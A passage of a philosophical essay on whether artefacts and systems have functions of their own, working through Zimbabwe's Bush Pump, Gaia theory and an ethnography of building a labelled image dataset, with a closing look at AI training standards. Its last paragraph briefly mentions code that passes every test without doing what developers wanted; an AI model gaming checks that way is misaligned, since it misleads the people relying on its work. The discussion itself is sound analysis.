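In the most promising loop, the pump brings up clean water, which helps to keep the villagers well. Villagers who are well can practise and teach repair, and their skill guides them when they fit a new seal to the pump. The borehole belongs beside the pump in this loop, since villagers patch its apron, which protects their water.

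Two of the three links look direct. Fitting the seal is the last step in making the pump able to lift water again, so the pump depends directly on the skill. The skill probably depends directly on the caretaker's body, because brain and muscles retain it. The third link, from the pump to the body, is indirect, because somebody carries the water home and drinks it, the gut absorbs it, and the kidneys regulate how much stays. Villagers' health therefore doesn't depend directly on any other constraint in the table, which leaves a gap in the loop.

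A defender could say that the gap comes from treating a whole body as one constraint. If the list included each person's heart, gut and kidneys, every organ would depend directly on another organ. The pump could then join the set, because it depends directly on the caretaker's skill and the organs depend on it indirectly. Montévil and Mossio's wording allows this, since a constraint must depend directly on another constraint, but others can depend on it indirectly.

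However, the enlarged set fails the last condition because it can be split in two. If we take a child out of the set, the child's organs still depend on one another, and so do all the remaining constraints, including the pump. The same is true for almost anyone else in the village. By this definition, a village is many self-maintaining systems that share a pump, rather than a single system.

A hermit who looked after a pump alone would be a harder case. His body, including his skill, would form a set without the pump, but the pump would not form one without him, so the set containing both would not split. He and the pump would count as a single system, as the spider and its web might, and the pump would have an intrinsic function in it. Requiring directness both ways would block this result, but the directness requirement is already the least justified part of the definition.

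### The factory, another well and the nation

Leaving out the factory makes little difference at first. De Laet and Mol note that if production stopped, villages with a pump would have no great trouble until they needed spare parts. Tyre rubber and steel bars would delay that need, though the tyre also comes from a factory. But no village can make a brass cylinder or a galvanized pipe, so a loop that seems to hold for months breaks over decades. Bodies also take in materials they cannot make, but they build their own working structures from them, whereas the village receives the working structure ready-made and replaces small pieces of it.

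Villagers may not even be able to change a seal by themselves. Morgan's *An experiment in the use of PVC pipe as a pump rod* (2024) lists a 75-millimetre cylinder below a 50-millimetre pipe as standard. The piston is too wide to come up through the pipe, so a repair team has to lift the whole string of pipes. Akvopedia's *Bush pump* says that maintenance takes lifting tackle and that installation needs well-trained area mechanics. Morgan's *Zimbabwe's user-friendly Bush Pump* (1995) describes a 50-millimetre cylinder with an open top, which lets the piston and its seal come up while the pipes stay in place, but this version raises less water per stroke. When Morgan later developed a larger one with heavier pipes, he expected little demand because it was harder to maintain, but everybody asked for it. The constraint on which the standard pump most directly depends is therefore often a mechanic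 from outside the village.

The loop also weakens if there is another well within walking distance. In the rainy season of 1988, only 32 per cent of Zimbabwe's rural population used an improved source of water, so most villages evidently survived without one. The pump could still have a function, since Mossio and colleagues allow for several regimes of self-maintenance. It would be more like an eye than a heart, with a function only in a way of life that relied on it. Once the women start walking past the pump to an older well, the village has moved to another regime, and its survival no longer sets a standard that the unused pump fails to meet.

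Widening the loop to include the factory and the state adds the missing producers, but neither depends on any one village's pump. De Laet and Mol write that the pump helps to build Zimbabwe as much as Zimbabwe builds the pump, by which they mean that pumps bring villages into the nation. A state can survive without enrolling every village, and the factory's workers may well get their water from taps. From the village's side, the factory therefore belongs to the environment.

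Each widening also brings in new things from outside, such as steelworks, aid donors and the forests that supply teak for the block. The links become less direct, and the set becomes easier to split, since one could remove a whole village and everything else would keep running. The procedure gives an observer no reason to stop before reaching the whole planet, which some scientists describe as self-regulating.

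### Whose function it would be

By the 2015 definition, the pump has no intrinsic function in an ordinary village. It comes closer to having one under the looser 2009 definition from Mossio and colleagues, because it clearly helps maintain the village. But the village only partly maintains the pump and does not produce it. The only system that both produces and maintains the pump is something like Zimbabwe as a whole.

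Even if one of these systems qualified, the pump would have a function only *for that system*. The pump itself would have nothing to gain or lose, just as a heart gets no separate benefit from pumping blood. But villagers who kept the pump dry as a monument would then be mistaken about its function.

Holt (2020) argues in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* that organisms also serve ends outside themselves, as partners in a symbiosis do, but that this differs fundamentally from the way artefacts serve people. One difference is that a gut bacterium that helps its host also maintains itself and can do well even when it does the host no good, whereas a pump that nobody drinks from does nothing well by any standard of its own. On this view, serving the village would not be enough to make the pump more than an artefact.

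### Too many self-maintaining systems

The village fails the strict test only because of detailed conditions about directness and splitting. That would worry anyone who suspects that the organizational account lets in too much, as Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions*. He starts with an old example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chemical knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody thinks that knocking people out is its function.

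Organizational theorists have added conditions to exclude such cases, but Garson argues that these conditions fail. The philosopher Gerhard Schlosser, for example, proposes that a system must be able to reach the same state by different routes. This excludes a leaking hose but not panic disorder. After one panic attack, a person watches for odd bodily sensations and is then more likely to misread one as a heart attack and panic again. The person also avoids whatever set off the first attack, and so never learns that it was harmless. The disorder maintains itself in several ways, yet doctors regard it as a dysfunction, not as a system whose parts have functions.

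Schlosser's condition would also favour the village, where people keep a pump going with leather, tyre rubber, bolts or bars. But the same village could provide a version of Garson's counterexample. De Laet and Mol describe what happens when no community forms around a pump: bolts stay loose, spanners vanish, and children throw stones down the borehole. Such neglect could easily sustain itself, because people have less reason to look after a broken pump. Yet it would be odd to say that the missing spanners had the function of keeping the pump neglected.

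Mossio and colleagues' own condition is organizational differentiation. Garson replies that panic disorder has it too, because vigilance, false beliefs and attacks each contribute something different. This is a fair objection if differentiation only means having parts with different effects, but the original condition also requires the system to have produced those parts. Read that way, it excludes the neglected pump, because neglect does not make any structures. It also counts against the well-kept pump, because the village has many different parts but made few of them.

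In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider (2024) gives a second reply, which relies on regulation. Some processes in a body keep it going, and others govern those processes. In panic disorder, the senses and nervous system signal danger when there is none, so they regulate the heart and adrenal glands badly. The disorder is also only a cycle inside a larger closed system and produces none of the body's parts. Billiard balls that bounced forever on a frictionless table would likewise keep moving without making any balls or cushions.

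I think this reply deals with panic disorder better than Garson allows. He objects that restricting functions to whole organisms would make the account less general, since its defenders also apply it to ecosystems. But the reply restricts functions to the largest closed system, whatever kind of thing that is.

The village regulates its pump. A member of the well committee greases the joints and reports faults, and a trained district employee makes repairs, orders parts and keeps records. But people do all of this regulating, and some of them work for the district. If the village still counted as a closed system, the rule about the largest system would imply that its inhabitants' bodies did not. This is a strong reason to deny that the village is closed, since the bodies are much clearer cases.

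Rider's main reply is that critics should treat closure as a model rather than a definition. A model cannot be general, realistic and precise at once, and this one gives up detail for generality. Its worth depends on whether it guides research, as it has in work on breast tissue, simulated metabolism and ecosystems. Rider imagines a nation whose members direct one another by radio to build the infrastructure they all need. A breakdown in communication would cause chaos, but nobody would call the faulty buildings tumours. Rider thinks this does not undermine a model that explains tumours as failures of coordination among cells.

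Closure is quite useful as a model of a village pump, because it separates the parts that wear out from whatever renews them. The British Geological Survey (BGS), in *New research could help provide a more reliable water supply for millions*, reports a similar division among hand pumps in rural Africa. Physical and engineering factors, such as water levels and the pump's condition, largely determine whether a pump fails, while social factors, such as access to spare parts, largely determine how long it stays out of use.

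But if closure is only a model, then saying that a pump lacks a function of its own means that the model fits pumps badly, and someone with a different research problem could choose another model. Defenders of the organizational account want to say more than that. Rider accepts that the theory aims to describe the real causal structure of living things. The defenders also use flames and hurricanes to show the limits of what has functions, so, as Garson points out, they can't fairly complain when he tests their account on other cases.

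### Maintenance without closure

The French sociologists Jérôme Denis and David Pontille study upkeep without requiring closure. Their 2015 article *Material Ordering and the Care of Things* describes the people who install and maintain signs in the Paris metro. The designers' manuals present the signs as standard and stable, but maintenance workers treat them as fragile things that keep changing. The signs remain stable only because the workers expect them to deteriorate. Denis and Pontille call this work the care of things.

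Their approach corrects a tendency in actor-network studies to follow inventors and stop once a device works. It also treats repair as a distinct kind of tie, which partly answers Latour's complaint that network descriptions make all connections look alike. A study of this kind on the Bush Pump would follow the greasing, the lost spanners and the mechanics with their lifting tackle. It would not have to settle whether the pump, in turn, maintains the people who repair it, although the case for an intrinsic function depends on that link.

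## Life on Earth as a self-regulating whole

If an observer keeps widening the loop around a village pump, the loop eventually includes the whole planet. Latour wrote a good deal about the planet in his later work, where he took up autonomy and self-making, ideas that belong more to the organizational account than to his own actor-network theory.

The *Gaia hypothesis* is that living things together regulate the chemistry of the air and oceans, and perhaps the climate, and so keep the Earth habitable. The chemist James Lovelock had the idea in 1965, while working for NASA on ways to detect life on Mars. The gases in the Martian atmosphere are close to chemical equilibrium, but the Earth's atmosphere contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other. Something must keep replacing them, and Lovelock concluded that living things do. He developed the hypothesis in the 1970s with the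 microbiologist Lynn Margulis. The novelist William Golding suggested naming it after the Greek earth goddess.

Critics objected that regulation on this scale would need foresight, which bacteria and plants lack. Lovelock and his former student Andrew Watson answered with a computer model called Daisyworld, which the philosopher Audronė Žukauskaitė (2020) describes in *Gaia Theory*. In the model, a slowly brightening sun warms a planet where only black and white daisies grow. While the sun is weak, black daisies spread, absorb its heat and warm the planet. As the sun gets stronger, white daisies replace them and reflect the light away, so the temperature stays roughly constant. The model shows that such regulation is possible without foresight, but not that the Earth works this way.

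### Three reasons why Gaia is not an organism

Lovelock often compared Gaia to an organism, and Margulis kept reminding him that it was not one. Latour and Timothy Lenton, who studies climate and the Earth system at Exeter, sided with Margulis. They give three reasons in *Extending the Domain of Freedom* (2018).

The first concerns food and waste. Animals eat other organisms or their remains, whereas Gaia lives on sunlight and inorganic matter. Plants do too, but they constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, while Gaia gains and loses hardly any and recycles what it has. There are also no other Gaias for it to deal with, so in their view it has no environment except itself.

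This is a real difference, but it is irrelevant to the organizational account. That account is based on which constraints renew which others, not on where the matter comes from. A sealed jar of pond life also recycles its matter and takes in only light and heat, and nobody would decide on that basis whether the jar was one organism or many.

The second reason is that Gaia has no uniform interior. Most of the circulating carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus has passed through living things, often many times, while the noble gases bypass life. Isoprene and dimethyl sulphide come only from organisms, but many other gases would exist without life, though in very different amounts. Latour and Lenton add that Shylock could expect to kill Antonio by cutting out a pound of his flesh, but removing a pound of life from Gaia would not kill it.

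The comparison with Shylock's pound of flesh is unfair, because a pound is a noticeable share of a merchant's body but a negligible share of all life. A better test would be to remove something comparable to an organ, such as all the bacteria that make nitrogen available to plants. It is far from obvious that Gaia would then carry on much as before. The mixture of living and nonliving matter in Gaia doesn't settle whether it is an organism either, since a hen with grit in its gizzard is still an organism.

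The third reason is about energy. The Earth absorbs roughly 120 petawatts of sunlight (a petawatt is a million billion watts), and living things capture about 0.1 of them. The Gulf Stream alone carries nearly one petawatt. *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, a later paper by Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, puts total photosynthesis at about 0.26 petawatts. Photosynthesizing organisms use half of that themselves, which leaves an amount close to the earlier figure. By this measure, life plays a minor part on a planet that existed long before it and will outlast it.

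Yet life changes what happens to the rest of the energy. The Earth's surface radiates about 400 watts per square metre. The atmosphere absorbs about 360 of these and sends about 330 back down, and organisms have greatly altered the mixture of gases that absorbs and emits this heat. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, that mixture is a constraint, because it affects the flow of heat without being changed by it. A constraint, like a valve, need not supply energy. So the third reason Latour and Lenton give against treating Gaia as an organism also explains how Gaia could contain a loop of constraints, in which living things renew the mixture of gases and the mixture keeps them at a temperature they can survive.

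Gaia still fails the strict definition of organizational closure, but for the same reason as the Zimbabwean village. The set can be split, because one could leave out an oak or almost any other organism. On Daisyworld, a white daisy's petals would then have their functions for the daisy itself, and cooling the planet would be a useful side effect. The cooling might count as a function only under the looser 2009 account, which allowed for functions in whole ecosystems. So Latour and Lenton are probably right that Gaia is not an organism, though none of their three reasons establishes it.

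### No whole above the parts

Their larger claim is that Gaia is not any kind of whole above its parts. "There is one Gaia, but Gaia is not 'a whole'", they write. They reject both the picture of a body that assigns roles and functions to its members and the picture of individuals whose interactions give rise to a higher level, because both pictures have two levels.

The idea comes from an earlier paper about searching databases, *The Whole is Always Smaller Than Its Parts* (Latour, Jensen and colleagues, 2012), which describes looking up a scholar called Hervé C. before a meeting. At first the searcher has only his name. A few clicks show that he is a professor at the Paris School of Management, has a doctorate from Penn and has written about how corporate stakeholders vote, and soon these details fit nobody else. Looking up the school then brings up a list of its academics, including Hervé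 C. The search has gone from a person to an institution and back without moving to a higher level. Each entry is a particular view of all the others. The paper calls such a view a *monad*, a term that the sociologist Gabriel Tarde took from Leibniz.

Another example uses 18 articles from 1991 that shared the keyword "self-organization". Each article also had authors, addresses and other keywords, so it contained much more than the one keyword they all shared. If the field of self-organization is just this overlap, the whole is smaller than any of its parts.

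The paper mainly argues against invoking an imaginary planner, which it calls the *dispatcher*. Biologists no longer believe that a spirit tells the ants in an anthill what to do. But when they marvel that ants build such a fine nest without a plan, they are still comparing the ants with a planner who does not exist. According to Latour and colleagues, the overall structure of the nest is a question for the person studying it, not for the ants.

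This is a good criticism of dispatchers, but it doesn't affect organizational closure. The 2015 definition mentions only constraints and how they depend on one another, with no controller directing them. The heart and the lungs keep each other going without instructions from the body. In that respect the definition has only one level, and Latour could have accepted it.

The overlap of attributes is a poor model of a body, however. A heart and a lung have little in common, and they are parts of one body because of what each does for the other, which a list of shared features would leave out. The paper also claims less than its title suggests. It restricts its argument to searches through data and acknowledges that nobody can yet make individual profiles of the ants in an anthill or the cells in an organ. It therefore gives little support to a claim about living bodies or a living planet.

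### Organisms that make their own laws

Latour and Lenton do not treat all actants alike in the Gaia paper. They define freedom as autonomy, the capacity to obey one's own laws, and credit every living thing with some of it because living things create the conditions under which they last and spread. Older theories placed organisms inside a frame supplied by something else, such as divine providence or the laws of mechanics. On their reading, Gaia has no order except the one that organisms have produced among themselves.

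Lenton and Latour also compare a living planet with a lifeless one. The lifeless planet stores almost no information, does little recycling and has no natural selection. It may settle into a stable state by chance, because unstable states don't last, but it can't build on that. On a living planet, whatever persists has more time to acquire new traits that help it persist. They use this to explain regulation without a designer, though they think the mechanism is weaker for the global climate than for, say, nutrient recycling in a forest.

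Latour and Lenton use one political vocabulary of agents, laws and freedom for both bacteria and people, much as Callon asked, but they don't extend it to nonliving things. The Gulf Stream is an actant, since sailors and climates would behave differently without it, and it carries almost ten times the energy that life captures. Yet they never suggest that it makes its own laws. As a rule of method, generalized symmetry allows this distinction, because they found it by following the chemical cycles. But their paper contradicts the stronger claim that there are only networks.

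They mark the difference rather loosely, though. A candle flame also creates the conditions that sustain it, and it can spread. The paper adds that life stores and processes information, and suggests that this gives it an unusual kind of agency. That criterion excludes the flame but would include a computer. Lovelock explored this possibility in his late book *Novacene*, in which intelligent machines take over the planet and eventually let Gaia die. The literary scholar Bruce Clarke called the idea science fiction when Datta interviewed him for *On Gaian Systems* in 2021.

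Latour and Lenton offer a better criterion in passing. They deny that Gaia is a machine because a machine has an engineer outside it, whereas if the Earth broke down there would be "no Cape Kennedy and no Houston to turn to". By this criterion, a machine is a thing that somebody else repairs. Latour passed over this distinction when he wrote about the broken door-closer, but his argument about Gaia depends on it.

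Latour and Lenton also concede that Gaia "has no whole in the way an animal body is whole". This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Margulis, who studied *holobionts*, organisms together with the microbes that live permanently in or on them. They conclude from her work that no life form can be separated from its outside, and that talk of parts and wholes makes little sense for living things. But the contrast with Gaia requires an animal to be a whole of some kind. They could have said that a body's parts depend on one another far more densely than a biosphere's parts do, which would also allow for the microbes, but that would be an organizational account of wholes, which they do not offer.

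### Wolfe's objection

Cary Wolfe, a literary and systems theorist, shares Latour's dislike of the idea that nature is a balanced whole, but his 2020 article on Latour's book *Facing Gaia* calls actor-network theory "far too blunt" an instrument to separate biological from physical causation. Wolfe returned to the book in *Jagged Ontologies in The Anthropocene, or, The Five Cs* (2023), and the first chapter of his *Jagged Ontologies* (2026) uses a version of the article's title. A "flat" ontology gives everything the same status. Wolfe wants a jagged one, in which living systems differ from their surroundings and from one another in ways that affect how they interact.

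He draws on the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argues that the biosphere is *non-ergodic*, meaning it never passes through all its possible states. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids, so only a tiny fraction can ever have existed, and which ones did depends on history. Kauffman also denies that evolution follows *entailing laws*, which would let someone deduce its course in advance.

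This is a good argument against reducing the history of life to physics, but it is a much weaker way to tell living from nonliving things. The pebbles on a beach never go through every possible arrangement either, and nobody could list in advance every use people will find for a screwdriver. Žukauskaitė quotes Wolfe's remark that relations among organisms are more unruly and unpredictable than those among "stones or vacuum cleaners". That may be true on average, but a faulty vacuum cleaner can be very unpredictable, and a bacterium swimming toward sugar is not especially unpredictable.

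Wolfe's other source, the philosopher Alicia Juarrero, comes closer to explaining the difference. She describes a *decoupling* between the small-scale and large-scale levels of a system. A body keeps its form while most of its molecules come and go, and the form limits what the molecules can do. Wolfe sees this as a kind of downward causation, from the pattern to the components. He also cites Juarrero's work on the closure of *context-sensitive constraints*, which make what happens at one point depend on what happens at another. In English spelling, for example, a *q* makes a *u* likely to come next. When such constraints depend on one another in a circle, as they do in a bacterium but not in a vacuum cleaner, the result is much like the loops that Montévil and Mossio define.

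Wolfe mostly uses this to explain why life is creative, and says less about what it means for a part to fail. But it does support his complaint about bluntness, since "actant" covers both the bacterium and the vacuum cleaner, and the theory has no other basic term that separates them.

He also accuses Latour of treating "system" as a synonym for command and control. The texts support this, since Latour looks for a dispatcher, finds none, and calls Gaia an outlaw and an "anti-system". Žukauskaitė reports Clarke's point that something can be a system without being a whole.

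### Gaia as a self-producing system

Clarke thinks that Gaia is autopoietic, or self-making. He follows Margulis, who called a single bacterial cell the smallest known autopoietic entity and Gaia probably the largest. In *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*, Clarke (2019) denies that this makes the planet alive. He calls Gaia *metabiotic*, meaning a self-producing system that arises from living and nonliving things together. One of his examples is limestone, which organisms built up from their remains, so much of the Earth's rock is a product of life as well as a setting for it.

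Clarke told Datta that actor-network theory lacks *operational closure*. Varela's term describes a network whose processes refer back to one another and so fix the network's identity. It is related to organizational closure but looser. A network in Latour's sense gathers elements together, but in Clarke's view it lacks the last step, in which they become a system that produces its own operations.

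Clarke accepts that such a system must make its own boundary. He describes Gaia as a film around the planet, about twenty kilometres thick on average, that fades into space above and hot rock below. He says Gaia is a membrane rather than having one. This seems to be the weakest part of his case. A cell builds the membrane that holds it together, whereas the air is held in place mainly by gravity, which no organism produces. Latour and Lenton claim, more defensibly, that life's influence now reaches deeper into the crust and higher into the atmosphere than it once did, but the limit of that influence need not hold anything together.

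Clarke's other difficulty is that his argument relies heavily on the phrase "maintains itself", which also describes a flame. He gives good examples of life and rock affecting each other, but he doesn't list which constraints renew which. Varela was willing in 1988 to call Gaia "living-like" and fully autonomous, but he had seen the danger years earlier, when he warned against confusing autopoiesis with autonomy in general.

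Žukauskaitė compares Latour with two other writers on Gaia. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers describes Gaia as an intruder that upsets human plans. Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, replaces autopoiesis with *sympoiesis*, or making-with, because she thinks nothing makes itself alone. Žukauskaitė argues that all three are doing systems theory, even when they deny it. She prefers Haraway's version, arguing that organisms must stay open to others and would die if totally enclosed.

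That last argument fails because no defender of autopoiesis proposes total enclosure, as Žukauskaitė's own summary of the theory makes clear. Her better evidence is *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a creature from the gut of an Australian termite that looks like one cell but consists of a larger cell and at least four kinds of bacteria. It is hard to say where one organism ends and another begins. But the difficulty is in deciding which processes belong to the loop, and dropping the idea of a loop would not help anyone decide. Clarke made a similar reply to Haraway when he told Datta that living boundaries are permeable and never absolute, but that without a boundary there would be nothing to sense the surroundings.

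### Tracing the edge from living things outward

Latour could answer Wolfe that he never denied the difference between bacteria and vacuum cleaners, only the existence of sealed individuals run by a manager. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *No organism can be reduced to its own action*, he argues that impenetrable agents, who calculate their own interest and treat everything else as external, come from economics and "are not biological creatures". He could add that he and Lenton deny that "everything is connected" and hold that organisms are intertwined in different ways. In 1997 he had admitted that his theory was bad at distinguishing kinds of connection, and the work on Gaia begins to distinguish some of them.

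The later paper even contains a method for drawing a boundary. To find Gaia's edges, according to Lenton and colleagues, an observer should:

1. identify all the living beings on Earth;
2. trace the chemical and material connections between them and what lies outside their membranes;
3. establish which of these connections matter to habitability, or to the persistence of life;
4. recognize Gaia as the entity that the resulting network isolates.

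The second step is ordinary actor-network practice, but the third gives the observer a reason to stop, so this network has an inside and an outside, unlike the networks Latour described in 1997. Lenton and colleagues contrast it with two rival definitions of the Earth system. NASA's includes every process on the planet, so a lifeless Mars could have such a system. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, which studied global change, started from the conditions people need. Both definitions suited the institutions behind them, much as each description of the Bush Pump suited a purpose. Gaia's boundary depends on what keeps life going, so a researcher can be wrong about where it lies.

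This is Latour's best available reply, and it is a strong one, but it does not get past its first step, which takes living beings as given. Lenton and colleagues define Life as everything descended from the last common ancestor of all living things. Descent distinguishes a bacterium from a vacuum cleaner, but not a living oak from a dead one, which has the same ancestors. The dead oak has lost the activity by which its parts renewed one another. Latour's method cannot begin without this distinction between the living and the dead, and nothing in his theory provides it.

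The same gap appears when Lenton and colleagues discuss errors. They write that the process by which stable arrangements come to last "necessarily involves making errors", and that present human activities appear to be one, but they don't say by whose standard. About 2.2 billion years ago, oxygen in the air began to rise from a trace toward its present level of about a fifth. The rise was a disaster for many of the microbes then alive, but animals could not exist without it. It was no error if the standard is the persistence of life as a whole, but a very large one if the standard is the survival of the species of the time, and the Gaia papers give no reason to choose between these standards. The failure was less ambiguous for a microbe that oxygen was poisoning, because its enzymes were failing to keep it alive.

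## An image-processing algorithm and its labelled data

Lenton and colleagues described some human activities as errors without saying by what standard. Computer scientists who build image-processing programs usually have to choose a standard before they can start. They assemble a set of images labelled with the right answers, called a *ground truth*, and count any output that differs from those answers as an error.

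The sociologist Jaton spent two years in a laboratory at a European technical institute. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes how two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher there built a labelled data set and an algorithm to go with it between November 2013 and June 2014. Jaton retold the story at greater length in *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). The methods predate large language models, and the researchers worked out much of the calculation themselves.

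The study belongs to the actor-network tradition. Jaton treats algorithms as actants among many others. He borrows Callon's term "obligatory passage point" for the reference set, because the group could neither design nor publish its algorithm without such a set.

### Agreeing on what is salient

The group wanted a program that would find the *salient* parts of a photograph, meaning those that first attract a viewer's attention. Such a program could help crop or compress pictures. But people differ about what catches their eye, and the researchers who tested the first such program on ordinary photographs in 1998 complained that they had no objective reference to compare it with.

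Jaton recounts that Liu and colleagues got around this problem in 2007 by narrowing the question to the single most salient object in a picture. From 130,099 images they picked 20,840 that seemed to contain just one such object, and three people drew a rectangle around it in each. Liu and colleagues reached agreement partly by discarding images that people disagreed about, keeping the roughly 13,000 on which the three rectangles largely coincided. Nine more people then marked 5,000 of those.

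A year later, Wang and Li pointed out that a program that closely traced an object's outline could score worse against these rectangles than a cruder program. They drew exact outlines for 300 of the images. So a reference set can be faulty too, but this one was faulty because people wanted the object's shape and had settled for a box around it. Wang and Li replaced one human standard with another that served the purpose better.

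### From photographs to a formula

The group in Jaton's study wanted to detect several objects at once, to include faces, and to rank everything by importance. No existing reference set covered this, so they made their own.

Jaton downloaded many of the photographs himself and had put 900 on the laboratory's server by mid-November. One of the students measured the faces in them and asked for about 200 more pictures with two or more large faces, because a wider range of cases would make it easier to fit a formula later. The group avoided famous people, whom viewers might mark just because they recognized them. In December they settled on 800 images, 632 of which included faces.

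The group then paid 30 online workers through a crowdsourcing company to draw rectangles around whatever they found salient, at a total cost of about $950. Exact outlines would have been more useful, but the group expected them to be sloppy or too expensive. Crowdworkers also have to meet the client's standard. According to Jaton, a client who judges a task invalid pays nothing for it, and the worker can seldom appeal.

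The researchers overlaid all the rectangles for a picture and kept the regions where enough overlapped. One student and Jaton traced the outlines of the salient things in those regions by hand, and each outlined feature received a value between 0 and 1. For a face, the value was the share of workers who had specifically marked it. In one photograph, 13 of 14 workers marked a woman's face, 12 marked a second face and 10 marked a third, so the correct values were 0.93, 0.86 and 0.71.

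The group then divided the set at random. The article says that they used 250 images to design the algorithm, while the book says that they used 200 and kept the other 600 for testing. Jin, Yildirim and colleagues (2015) appear to report the same project in *Modeling the Importance of Faces in Natural Images*, since they also have 800 images, 632 of them with faces. They fitted their formula for faces to 152 further images, but the book places those 152 in the training set. On either account, the researchers tested the formula on images they had not fitted it to.

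The formula predicts a face's importance, ψ, from the share of the image that the face fills, s, and the number of faces in the image, n:

ψ ≈ exp[ −(log s − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² − (log n − μ₂)² / 2σ₂² ]

The logarithms are to base 10. They bring the two quantities onto comparable scales, since face sizes in the training images ran from 0.0003 to 0.75 and the number of faces from 1 to 98. The fit gave μ₁ = −1.172, μ₂ = 0.4308, σ₁ = 0.9701 and σ₂ = 0.7799. The resulting surface is bell-shaped and highest when a picture has two or three faces, each filling about 7 per cent of it. Jin and colleagues report that the fit accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in the workers' values.

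The three faces in the example fill 6.5, 1.4 and 0.8 per cent of the photograph, and the formula gives them values of 1.00, 0.78 and 0.63. Ten workers marked the smallest face, which makes its correct value 10/14, or 0.71, so the formula is off by about 0.08. If one of those workers had not marked it, the correct value would have been 9/14, or 0.64, and the same output would have been off by only about 0.01.

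The way the group counted rectangles also affected the result. The researchers had started by assuming that one large face matters more than many small ones. But their formula gives a single face that fills half the picture a score of only 0.57, less than the smallest face in the example. Jin and colleagues explain that when a face is very large, people tend to mark the eyes or mouth rather than the whole face. A program that gave such a face the top value would be wrong by this standard, though many viewers would probably agree with that value.

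### Scores, reviewers and rival reference sets

Researchers in this field usually score a program by its precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are targets in the reference set, and *recall* is the share of those targets that it detects. In Jaton's example, a program detects 42 things, 30 of which are targets, and the set contains 48 targets. Its precision is 30/42, or about 0.71, and its recall is 30/48, or about 0.63.

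The group's algorithm did better than eight published ones on the new set. Reviewers for a major conference still rejected the paper in June 2014, largely because the group had tested the algorithm only on its own images. One of the students told Jaton that testing on the older sets would have been pointless, since most had no more than ten pictures with faces and tended to show a bird or a car in the centre. The group later submitted the same algorithm and images to a smaller conference, this time with the reference set as the main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

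Jaton concludes that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths", and that two algorithms built from sets with different targets cannot be ranked against each other. The first claim fits his evidence well, but the second is too strong. Anyone can run both algorithms on both sets and report the four results. He is confident that the group's algorithm would have lost on the older sets, but the group never made the comparison. Jin and colleagues also retrained three of the rival methods on the new images and still beat them, so those three did not lose just because they had been trained on different images. People could also compare the two algorithms by how well they crop holiday photographs, a purpose that neither reference set fully captures.

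### A standard from outside the program

Whether the program's output is right depends on the reference set used to judge it. If the group's program marks a small face at the edge of a crowded picture, it may be right by the group's set but wrong by a set that allows only one central object. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, calls the biases built into such sets "contingent external referents", which define what an algorithm has to learn and make it possible to measure its performance. The program's function is therefore ascribed, and the reference set imperfectly records what "salient" means to the people who want salient things found.

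The term "saliency map" came from research on the brain, where it meant the result of a fast, automatic stage of visual attention. If a frog's visual system stops picking out flies, the frog catches less food, and its body has less material to rebuild itself, including its eyes and brain. On the organizational account, this is a failure even if nobody has ever labelled a fly. If the group's program marked nothing in any photograph, its recall would be zero, but its code would remain intact.

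Researchers copy the programs that score well and abandon the ones that score badly, but marking a face in a photograph does nothing itself to produce or renew a program's code. One could still argue that finding salient objects helps a program persist, much as noticing flies helps a frog, though only through what the researchers do.

It is also hard to say whether the reference set is part of the algorithm. Jaton writes that the algorithm was more than its ground truth but could not have existed without it, and that an algorithm in use invokes and partly reproduces the set behind it. This correctly describes the set's influence, but the finished face formula needs only its four constants, so the researchers could have deleted all the photographs without affecting it. The program keeps a form that something else gave it, as a web does after its spider dies.

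### What the laboratory study added

A description of the finished program would include the formula but not the people whose rectangles determined its constants. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Jaton says that critics of algorithms had relied on reports, software and academic papers that no longer showed the "fragile scaffolding" used to build them. That is only partly true here, because Jin and colleagues describe the rectangles, the overlaps and the hand-drawn outlines. Jaton was in the room, so he could also record the reasons for the choices, such as why the workers drew rectangles and why basketball players were unsuitable. He could see, too, that the group had chosen some photographs with a future formula in mind.

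Unlike Latour in his account of the door-closer, Jaton identifies the standard and shows how people made it, including what it cost. He recommends studying algorithms both as solutions to a given problem and as means of retrieving answers that people have already defined. The second approach allows people to argue about the answers as well as the mathematics.

Jaton assumes that algorithms stop being useful unless people keep adjusting them to changing circumstances, but he says that his book does not deal with this maintenance. The online workers also remain anonymous, so readers do not learn what they thought they were marking.

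Jaton also omits the comparison with organisms, although he comes close to it. He remarks that Mark Zuckerberg needs oxygen and food to remain himself as he moves around, whereas a jar of Nutella changes much less as it travels. He treats this as a difference in how durable and mobile the two actants are, and does not distinguish the body as the one that renews its own parts.

### Human ratings and automatic checks

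Some reference sets depend much less on opinion than this one. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) studies a benchmark for predicting neoantigens, which are abnormal protein fragments from tumours that a patient's immune system may recognize. Whether immune cells respond to a fragment is a fact about the patient, and labellers could all be wrong about it.

Training practices now vary in a similar way. For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers still have people write example answers or say which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, they often use automatic checks, such as comparing a result with the known answer, running code against tests, or passing a proof to a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 language model with automatic checks on problems that had definite answers and with a model of human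 preferences on more open-ended requests.

*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Jaton's short essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, extends his argument to generative AI. He writes that in self-supervised learning, which underlies most such systems, researchers use target outputs only for evaluation. This understates the role of targets, since a language model is trained to predict the next word of a text that somebody has usually already written. Training uses that word as the standard even though nobody labelled it as correct.

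Automatic checks can make the verdict on a particular output independent of anyone's opinion. A gap in a proof remains however many raters approve it. But a standard can be independent of opinion without belonging to the thing it applies to. A sensor could establish whether the door at La Villette was shut, but the people inside would still be the ones who wanted it shut. Developers likewise choose the problems and decide that passing is what counts. If code passes every test without doing what they wanted, they blame the tests, as Wang and Li blamed the rectangles.

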